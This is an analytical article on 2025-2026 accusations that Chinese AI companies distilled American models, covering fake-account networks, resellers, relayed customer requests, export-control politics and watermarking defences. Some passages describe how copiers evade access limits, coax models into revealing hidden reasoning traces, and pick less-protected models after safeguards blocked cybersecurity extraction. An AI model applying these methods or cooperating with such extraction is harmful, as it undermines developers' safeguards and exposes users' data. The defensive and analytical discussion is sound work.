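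A better defence is that a distilled chatbot competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot trained on novels does not replace any particular novel. The decision against Ross partly supports this, since Ross had used Westlaw's material to build a competing product. Many authors and publishers would reply that AI-written text already competes with theirs, and the judge in the Meta case took that kind of harm seriously. Stanford had also paid OpenAI for its examples, whereas OpenAI had not paid most of the people whose writing went into its models.

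The inconsistency also gives developers a practical reason not to sue. Websites increasingly add "do not train" clauses to their terms. If OpenAI persuaded a court to enforce its ban, publishers could cite the ruling against OpenAI. If it lost, the decision might weaken every other restriction in its terms. Henderson and Lemley suspect that Google has tolerated the scraping of YouTube for similar reasons. Lichtenberg reported that, as of late February 2026, Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the companies it accused. It had cut off the access it knew about and was asking the US government for tighter export controls.

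## Allegations of large-scale distillation

Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and published their method. Since January 2025, American developers have accused Chinese companies of secretly collecting far more answers from their models through fake accounts. Nearly all the figures come from the accusers. Moonshot, one of the companies they name most often, denies that its flagship model is a copy.

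### How an alleged campaign works

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for what it calls national security reasons. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers in bulk therefore needs an intermediary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how proxy resellers, also known as "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The requests reach Anthropic from many accounts that seem unrelated.

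Resellers also spread requests across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned such accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Traffic from a reseller is not in itself evidence that anyone is training a model, because much of a reseller's business may have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic investigated one reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone drafting a grant application about poxviruses. It also found that a Chinese app studio had used resellers to run fake dating profiles.

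Once they have access, people trying to copy a model send it requests in bulk. A single request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, may look harmless. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations on a request arrive from hundreds of accounts and all target the same narrow skill. It says the campaigns concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools.

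A student model can learn from a teacher model's grades instead of imitating its answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The copier saves the answers and, where possible, the reasoning traces. Developers often hide or summarise these traces, so copiers allegedly write requests designed to make the model reveal them. A copier can also buy other people's conversations with the model. Some resellers record and sell their customers' conversations, often without the customers' knowledge.

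The developer then has to clean this material by removing bad answers, tidying the format and turning long conversations into usable examples. Anthropic alleges that two of the companies it accuses, Zhipu and Xiaomi, had Claude do much of this work too. That would explain how Anthropic could observe a stage that normally happens on the developer's own computers. Finally, the developer trains the student model on the saved answers and may add reinforcement learning, a step the accuser can seldom observe.

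### From DeepSeek to Alibaba

The first prominent accusation followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek seemed to have caught up with OpenAI using older chips and much less money. Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, promoted this as an explanation for DeepSeek's progress. A common reaction, expressed in 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*, was that OpenAI had itself trained its models on data taken without permission.

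These reports described an investigation, not a finding, but some people later treated the matter as settled. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called the creation of R1 the "first highly publicized distillation attack". He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. That term could mean many things, so the description alone does not establish that the data came from OpenAI.

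OpenAI began raising its concerns privately soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it put them in a letter to the House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. The News International quotes OpenAI's claim that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also wrote that most such activity originated in China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026).

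Google published its own complaint on the same day. The company described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English, and called such activity "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft", according to Computer Weekly. The number of prompts was modest by research standards, as Ye and colleagues had used 200,000 in their published experiment with GPT-5-Chat.

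Anthropic's disclosure on 23 February involved much larger numbers. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together the three made a convenient headline, but their shares were very unequal:

- *MiniMax:* over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.
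- *Moonshot:* over 3.4 million exchanges, through hundreds of accounts. It allegedly began with a broad range of skills, including programming and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.
- *DeepSeek:* over 150,000 exchanges. Some asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted for teaching its own models to avoid such subjects.

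DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for less than 1% of the total. If Anthropic's count is right, DeepSeek's campaign was close in size to Google's example and to ordinary academic experiments. It differed from those experiments in its alleged use of fake accounts.

Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It said the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the "largest known distillation attack" against its models, according to Lawfare. The Standard reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

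The campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily send. The accounts were probably busier than this while active, since Anthropic may have banned many of them during the campaign. The low average suggests why copiers would want so many accounts. The limit on requests per customer that Shevlane had suggested would do little against a copier who can pose as 25,000 customers.

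### The September 2026 accusations

On 10 September, within days of a US government advisory that accused six Chinese companies, Anthropic published a longer report that named seven: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, the phone maker Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. Anthropic gave totals for five of them, over periods ranging from two weeks to three months. The daily averages below are calculated from its figures, counting May to July as 92 days.

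| Company | Exchanges (more than) | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Collected reasoning traces to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Relayed its users' requests to Claude and collected traces |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Relayed some users' requests to Claude and collected traces |
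| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Collected traces and had Claude clean them |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Sent its users' saved conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so ranking the companies by total is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter also cannot simply be added to Alibaba's 151 million, because both counts cover May and early June.

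DeepSeek's figure is also about 80 times its February total. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its collection, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. The February disclosure did not give the period its total covered, which limits the comparison.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company copied. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean material it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges provided answers to Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. That would break Anthropic's access rules, but it is closer to using Claude as an engineer without permission than to distillation.

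Anthropic says that at the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic also says some of the accounts had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Several companies therefore seem to have shared resellers, which makes it harder to tell whose requests an account was carrying.

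Zhipu allegedly chose its targets partly by how well they were protected. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards degraded the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges with Claude. This resembles the use of ShareGPT conversations to train Vicuna, except that ShareGPT's users had chosen to post them. SenseTime allegedly also used Claude directly, to write its distillation software and monitor training.

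The claim about MiniMax depends more on inference. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and concludes that the reseller's purpose was to collect training data. That is plausible, especially after the February accusation, but reselling popular American models to people who cannot buy them directly could also be profitable.

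On 30 September, OpenAI made a new accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describing efforts, starting in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or reached stored user conversations. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported this as an accusation against Moonshot itself. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported the narrower claim that individuals associated with Moonshot were behind parts of the campaign, and noted that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence for it.

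### Conversations relayed to Claude

In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes answered their own customers with Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded questions sent to its Kimi model to Claude through fraudulent accounts, then gave customers Claude's answers under Kimi's name. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days from 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Most of the accounts seemed to be in Singapore or Japan.

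Anthropic says DeepSeek was more selective, picking out people who used its models through coding tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code, and relaying some of their requests. Xiaomi allegedly answered users with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations and later sent them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have extended a free trial of one model partly to gather more conversations, since most of the collection began as the trial was ending.

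Relaying and distillation are separate accusations, and either could be true without the other. A company that relayed requests but never trained on the answers would have deceived its customers without copying anything. Anthropic alleges that both companies also saved exchanges for training. Real customers' requests would be valuable for this because they cover the tasks people want done, which a copier would otherwise have to guess.

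Moonshot may also have had a simpler motive for letting Claude answer some customers, which was to save its own computers for other work. On 19 July it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand for its latest model was close to exceeding its computing capacity. Anthropic does not date the ten days of relaying, so it is unclear whether they coincided with the shortage.

If the allegation is true, the customers had more reason to complain than Anthropic did. Anthropic describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who submitted surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to what the user thought was Kimi. In another case, requests relayed by DeepSeek exposed working login details for a Russian government database. These users had chosen a Chinese model, but their data went to an American company. Xiaomi's saved conversations contained names,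 email addresses and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic thinks these practices probably broke privacy laws and the companies' own terms of service.

### Open use of American outputs in China

Chinese researchers have also publicly described their use of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, November 2026). Companies have developed software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

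Some of the papers describe methods very like Alpaca's. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

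Alibaba researchers published a more systematic version in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the results, and trained small Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

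A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team with little computing power can pay once for an expensive answer from an American model, keep it and use it repeatedly to train a local model. This is the usual economic case for distillation, and it would apply equally to a small company in Europe.

According to the review, Alibaba's own researchers have reported training Qwen models on the outputs of American models. This makes Anthropic's allegation more believable, but falls well short of confirming it. The Alibaba paper concerned a different teacher model, came out a year earlier and described a practice that the researchers evidently felt no need to hide. Both this work and Alpaca may have broken OpenAI's terms.

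The papers are much weaker evidence of fraud. A researcher who names GPT-4o as a source does not reveal whether the account was genuine, who paid for it or whether a reseller was involved. The scale also differs, as Anthropic attributes about 14,000 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as there were examples in the Shanghai team's dataset. A developer running a secret campaign with stolen cards would be unlikely to describe it in a journal, so the absence of such admissions is weak evidence either way.

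Reuters found that, in official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use, particularly in manufacturing, but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

### Replies from Moonshot and the Chinese government

Moonshot publicly denied copying another model before the most detailed accusations appeared. Its Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, attracted wide attention in mid-July 2026, along with rumours that it was distilled. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, told reporters that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture, not from copying an existing model. He described a more efficient way of handling long texts and a new training method that he said doubled the value of each piece of data. 李 (2026) also reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that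 Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, had criticised K3 but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

This is a good answer to the charge that K3 is just a copy. It is a weaker answer to the accusation that Moonshot used Claude's answers at some point in training, because a developer can design a new architecture and still train it partly on a rival's outputs. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Outsiders could then check what Huang said about the design, but the weights would not include a list of the training data.

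A day after Huang spoke, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's outputs, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

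Xian's reply shows that Moonshot could not have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. It does not rule out a late round of fine-tuning, which can be quick, as Alpaca's was, or address Moonshot's alleged collection from older Claude models. However, the evidence Anthropic has published concerns Moonshot's use of Claude in general and does not establish that Fable contributed to K3. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's.

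Moonshot's July statements also do not answer the allegation that it relayed customers' questions to Claude. They concern how the company built K3, and Anthropic published the allegation seven weeks later.

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations more broadly, insisting that China's AI sector made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Chinese officials took a less absolute position in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Their defence of distillation does not address the main factual dispute, because Anthropic also considers distillation legitimate when a developer has permission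 and is complaining about fake accounts and stolen credentials.

### The companies' interest in export policy

Critics have also accused the American side of acting for political reasons. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that AI experts called the White House's claims about K3 "political" and "reckless", and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) criticises American companies for treating a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security. Some critics suspect that the companies timed their disclosures to win tighter controls on exports to China.

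This suspicion has some basis. OpenAI addressed its February letter to a congressional committee devoted to competition with China. Anthropic devoted part of its February announcement to export controls, and it sent its June letter about Alibaba ahead of a Senate hearing on AI. But the June letter came only five days after the campaign it described ended, so Anthropic may simply have reported what it had just found. The letter's audience is better evidence of Anthropic's motive than its date, because companies write to senators when they want them to act.

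Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, so part of what Anthropic wanted was new. Anthropic also used the accusations to defend the controls on advanced chips. It argued that China's rapid progress, seemingly made without the best chips, did not show that the controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so limiting their sale would also limit copying.

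The first part of this argument could well be right, though it conveniently lets Anthropic treat the best evidence against the chip controls as evidence for them. The second part is weaker, because the heavy computation happens on Anthropic's computers while a copier collects answers, and fine-tuning on saved answers usually takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Reinforcement learning can take much more, so a shortage of chips would still hinder copiers. But the former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals precisely to developers who lack computing power, and Reuters concluded that it could make the controls less effective.

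American technology companies do not all share Anthropic's position. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it, according to Caixin's summary. Nvidia and Meta have commercial interests in the issue, since Nvidia sells chips and Meta publishes open-weight models. Microsoft had joined OpenAI in investigating DeepSeek 18 months earlier, which makes its signature more striking, but a company can consistently use distillation and object to fake accounts.

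A political motive does not make Anthropic's figures false. Publishing them also has a commercial disadvantage, because Anthropic depends on selling access to its models and is telling customers and investors that competitors can copy some of what makes them valuable. The company also had few alternatives to lobbying. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over civil lawsuits because neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation. Anthropic says it has consistently supported export controls, so the distillation campaigns gave it a new justification for a policy it already favoured.

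## How far distillation can be proved, and how much it transfers

An accusation of distillation contains three claims: that a company collected answers from a rival's model, that it trained its own model on them, and that this improved the model. Each needs its own evidence. An American developer can watch much of the collecting on its own computers, but it can't watch the training, which happens on someone else's. Even the company that did the training would find the improvement hard to measure, because it would have to build the same model again without the answers.

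### Account and payment records

Anthropic's case is strongest on the collection of its models' outputs. In February it attributed each of the three campaigns it had found to a particular company "with high confidence", based on IP addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same people behaving the same way on their platforms.

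The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used the request data to trace them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

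Data matching several senior employees of one company seems unlikely to have turned up by chance. But almost nobody outside Anthropic can check this evidence, so most people have to trust Anthropic's summary. Anthropic holds the logs, and publishing them would expose customers and show copiers how they were detected. Cloud providers and payment companies hold other parts of the evidence, and a court could demand the rest.

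Some of the evidence could also have explanations other than distillation. Resellers carry requests from unrelated customers, so two accounts that share a payment card may have only a reseller in common. A Moonshot engineer might also use Claude for everyday programming, which would break Anthropic's access rules but would not train a model. That could explain a few accounts, but hardly millions of repetitive requests aimed at the same skills. Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on the volume and pattern of the requests, which outsiders cannot inspect either.

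OpenAI was more careful in September, describing the activity it had disrupted as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which leaves room for other purposes. Account records don't show what a recipient did with an answer after it left the developer's computers, so that has to be inferred. The inference is strongest for MiniMax, because the timing of the collection matched a product's schedule, but even there the evidence is circumstantial.

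### Names and writing style

After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that the model sometimes called itself ChatGPT, and some took this as proof of copying.

A model's claim to be another company's model is weak proof that it was distilled from that model. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, including the ones that trained Vicuna, so a model that learns from web pages may learn that chatbots usually call themselves "ChatGPT", even if its developer never opened an OpenAI account. A correct answer is equally weak proof that a developer didn't copy, since a developer that did can easily train its model to give the right name. And if Moonshot relayed some customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a "Kimi" that called itself Claude might really have been Claude. That would be evidence that Moonshot deceived customers, but not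 that it trained Kimi on Claude's answers.

Outsiders can also compare how two models write, including the phrases they use most, the length of their answers and their use of headings and lists. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Asking Back* that such accidental similarities can support an accusation but cannot replace a mark that the teacher model's developer deliberately planted. Chatbots can also write alike because their developers train on many of the same web pages and may buy examples from the same suppliers, and nobody knows how alike two chatbots would be if neither had learned from the other.

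Searching for copied passages also has problems, though it sounds stricter. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) note that a model may fail to reproduce text it was trained on, and may by chance produce a passage that was not in its training data. They add that, for large language models, most methods of deciding whether a given text was in the training data do little better than guessing. They argue that companies that suspect a competitor of distilling their models "lack statistically grounded methods" to support the accusation.

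### Marks that survive training

Xu and colleagues want to supply such a method. The idea is to mark the teacher's answers before anyone collects them, then look for the mark in suspected students. They build on a text watermark from 2023, which works as follows:

1. Before the teacher writes each token, a secret key and the last few tokens together pick out a "green list", a random share of the vocabulary.
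2. The teacher slightly favours tokens on that list. Readers should not notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find too many.
3. A student trained on the answers picks up a fainter version of the same preference.
4. The teacher's developer gives the suspected student many pieces of text to continue, and counts how often its next token is green.

Suppose the green list contains half the vocabulary and the developer tests 1,000 token choices. A student with no connection to the teacher would pick about 500 green tokens. The suspected student picks 560. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by luck, is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or 15.8, so the result lies

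$$z = \frac{560 - 500}{15.8} \approx 3.8$$

standard deviations above what chance predicts. An unconnected model would score this high less than once in ten thousand tests. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula:

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices tested, $g$ is the share that were green and $\gamma$ is the share expected by chance. For 560 green choices out of 1,000, $p$ is $e^{-7.2}$, so an unconnected model would score this high at most about one time in 1,300. But $p$ is not the probability that the accused company is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence.

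A company that mixes the teacher's answers with a lot of other data should end up with a fainter mark. The tester can make up for this with a longer test, as the same formula shows:

| Choices tested | Green choices | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 (52%) | 0.0003 |

If the student is an open-weight model, the tester can read its exact probabilities instead of sampling its choices. This would help in the current disputes, because several of the accused companies publish their weights.

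The drawback is that a stronger mark makes the teacher worse, since it sometimes has to choose a less suitable word. Xu and colleagues reduce this cost by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn from. They cannot know which student a copier will train, so they use a substitute, called a proxy model, and give each token the score

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(c_t - L)$$

where $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for token $t$, $c_t$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is not, and $L$ is the total probability of all the green tokens. The teacher then becomes more likely to write tokens with high scores.

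Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.60, "thus" 0.39 and "ergo" 0.01, and that "so" and "ergo" are green. $L$ is 0.61. "So" scores $0.60 \times 0.39$, or 0.234, while "ergo" scores only 0.0039, so the new method barely promotes "ergo". The older watermark would have promoted both words equally, and a teacher that keeps writing "ergo" sounds odd.

In tests on school mathematics problems, the new method lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. That is an improvement, but 0.01 is still weak evidence for a public accusation. A developer that tested 40 innocent models for five different keys, and accused every company whose model had a $p$ below 0.01, could make two false accusations.

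In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) object to marks based on token counts because false alarms give a copier "plausible deniability". They put the mark in the content instead. A second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning traces, keeping the answers correct, and adds an arbitrary link between a trigger and a target. A student that has learned the link will respond to the trigger with the target, which an unrelated model is very unlikely to do. Ma and colleagues report that a few questions are enough to detect the mark, with essentially no false alarms.

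The method works only if copiers train on the rewritten traces. OpenAI's September complaint was about people who manipulated its models into revealing the hidden reasoning. Copiers who did that would probably get the original traces, before a rewriting model had added any mark.

Yang and colleagues marked the teacher's answers by giving it a hidden instruction to end them with a follow-up question. In their simplest experiment, a small Qwen model trained on the marked answers ended 450 of 452 test answers with a question mark, compared with 23 of 452 for one trained on unmarked answers. They then trained 63 small students from three model families on answers from Meta's Llama 3.3, using several versions of the mark. With the strongest version, students based on Google's Gemma asked follow-up questions 89% as often as the teacher, those based on OLMo 81% as often, and those based on Qwen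 45% as often. So the mark's strength in the student depends a good deal on which base model the copier chooses.

A habit this obvious is easy to delete, so Yang and colleagues tried marking only about a fifth of the answers. The student models still picked up a detectable trace. Twenty people who tried the different versions rated them almost the same. When the researchers reworded the users' prompts, the teacher model asked its question only about two-thirds as often. They left the rewording of answers to later work, which is a serious gap because copiers clean and rewrite answers before training, and earlier studies found that rewriting can remove token-based marks.

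All three methods also require the mark to be in the answers before the copier collects them, so a developer that starts marking today cannot use them to test a model trained on last year's answers. Anthropic's February announcement reports no test of this kind on the accused companies' models.

A positive result could also have an innocent explanation. Customers often post a teacher's answers online, and a company that trained on those web pages could pick up the mark without using fake accounts. A developer could help rule this out by giving a suspected network of accounts its own key. Finding that key's mark in a student would connect the student to those accounts, not just to the teacher's answers in general. Outsiders would still need the key to repeat the test, but anyone who has it can forge the mark, so a court or a trusted laboratory would probably have to do the checking.

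### What students learn from teachers

Proving that a company trained on a rival's answers would not establish how much its model gained. Early research suggested that the gain was small. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using different amounts of its output. People who compared the answers rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT. On tests of knowledge and skill, however, the imitations closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training examples covered heavily. They wrote in ChatGPT's confident style but were less accurate, which the raters often failed to notice.

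This helps explain why Alpaca and Vicuna looked so good in their makers' evaluations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from building better base models than from collecting more imitation data. Chinese developers have since built much better base models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2023 Berkeley study, so that study is weak evidence of what K3 could learn from a teacher model.

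A student model evidently learns a lot from its teacher's reasoning traces as well as from the final answers. Ma and colleagues made a teacher's traces harmful to train on while keeping its final answers correct, which lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. Accuracy fell more in more capable students, apparently because they learned the faulty reasoning more thoroughly.

Anthropic reported a more direct comparison in October 2026. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. With summarised traces, the score was 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems solved, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

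The comparison measures the advantage of a full trace over a summary, not the total benefit of distilling Claude. Measuring the total benefit would require the student's score before training, but the paper gives neither that score nor the student model's name. A student that had already scored 70% would have learned almost nothing from the summaries, while one that had scored 40% would have learned a great deal, and hiding the full traces would then leave copiers with most of the benefit.

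The choice of test adds some doubt. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had entered models' training data, and criticised some of its tests as flawed. Contamination inflates scores, but it would inflate both of Anthropic's scores if they came from the same student model. It could still distort the gap between them if Claude had memorised some of the solutions, since a full trace might pass on more of them than a summary would.

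OpenAI has found the same general pattern. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that its student models, trained on programming and defensive security tasks, did better when given exact reasoning traces than when given summaries. The advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Both companies sell models whose reasoning they want to protect, so they would be happy to publish these results. But it would be surprising if a student model learned as much from a summary as from the original.

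Training on more of a teacher model's outputs does not always improve the student. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, wrote in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. He considers choosing and mixing such data a research problem in its own right, and thinks Chinese developers have probably become very good at it.

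### Distillation's share of China's progress

In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in November 2026, a US official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

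All three spoke to Reuters anonymously, and each side has an interest in its answer. If distillation is the main reason, the American lead looks safe as long as developers protect their models. People close to the Chinese companies naturally prefer an explanation that credits the companies' own engineers. Neither side gave Reuters a measurement.

Lambert made a rough estimate in February from Anthropic's first set of figures. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax together roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. He and his colleagues had used about 20 billion tokens of such examples to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model, and he thought a dataset ten times as large would be quite reasonable. He therefore believed that the two companies had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges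 to have a negligible effect on its next major model, and guessed that they were the work of a small team that most of the company knew nothing about.

Overall, Lambert did not consider distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies had achieved. One of his reasons was that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in this training goes into generating answers, and the student model has to generate them itself rather than use a rival's saved answers. This argument is good but incomplete, because a teacher model can still write the problems and grade the answers, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

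But he also thinks, like the former Alibaba engineer, that distillation helps make up for a shortage of chips, which supports the other side. If he is right, distillation would matter most to the companies that Washington has tried to hold back. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, lists distillation as one of three ways to catch up, along with espionage and closing the gap in computing power through smuggled, rented or domestically made chips.

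Lambert's estimate is now out of date. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone. On his assumptions, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times his February total for Moonshot and MiniMax. The amount of useful training data is probably much lower, since not every exchange was for training. Still, the new figure weakens the case, based on the February numbers, that distillation is a side issue.

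Arguing about the "main reason" may also be a mistake, because the factors depend on one another. The 2023 experiments suggest that a student needs a strong base model and a good training system before a teacher's answers can help it much. Suppose a model scores 50 with neither good engineering nor a teacher's answers, 60 with good engineering alone, 52 with the answers alone and 75 with both. The engineers can say that their work alone accounts for 10 points of the 25-point gain, and the teacher's answers alone for only 2. A critic can reply that removing the answers would lower the score by 15 points. Both are right, but the critic's figure is more useful for judging policy, because it is an estimate of what a successful defence would achieve.

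### The delay of GLM-5.5

The closest thing to a real test came in autumn 2026, when American developers made their models harder to distil. Anthropic began restricting new API accounts at the end of August. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence by October suggested that its measures had cut copiers' data collection by around 90 to 99%. If Chinese models depended heavily on that data, their progress should have slowed.

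KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing Reuters and The Information, reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but was now aiming for the end of the year. Insiders blamed both better protection against distillation and American chip restrictions. The restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all access to computing power abroad, it might need twelve months or more between leading models, up from six, and Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027.

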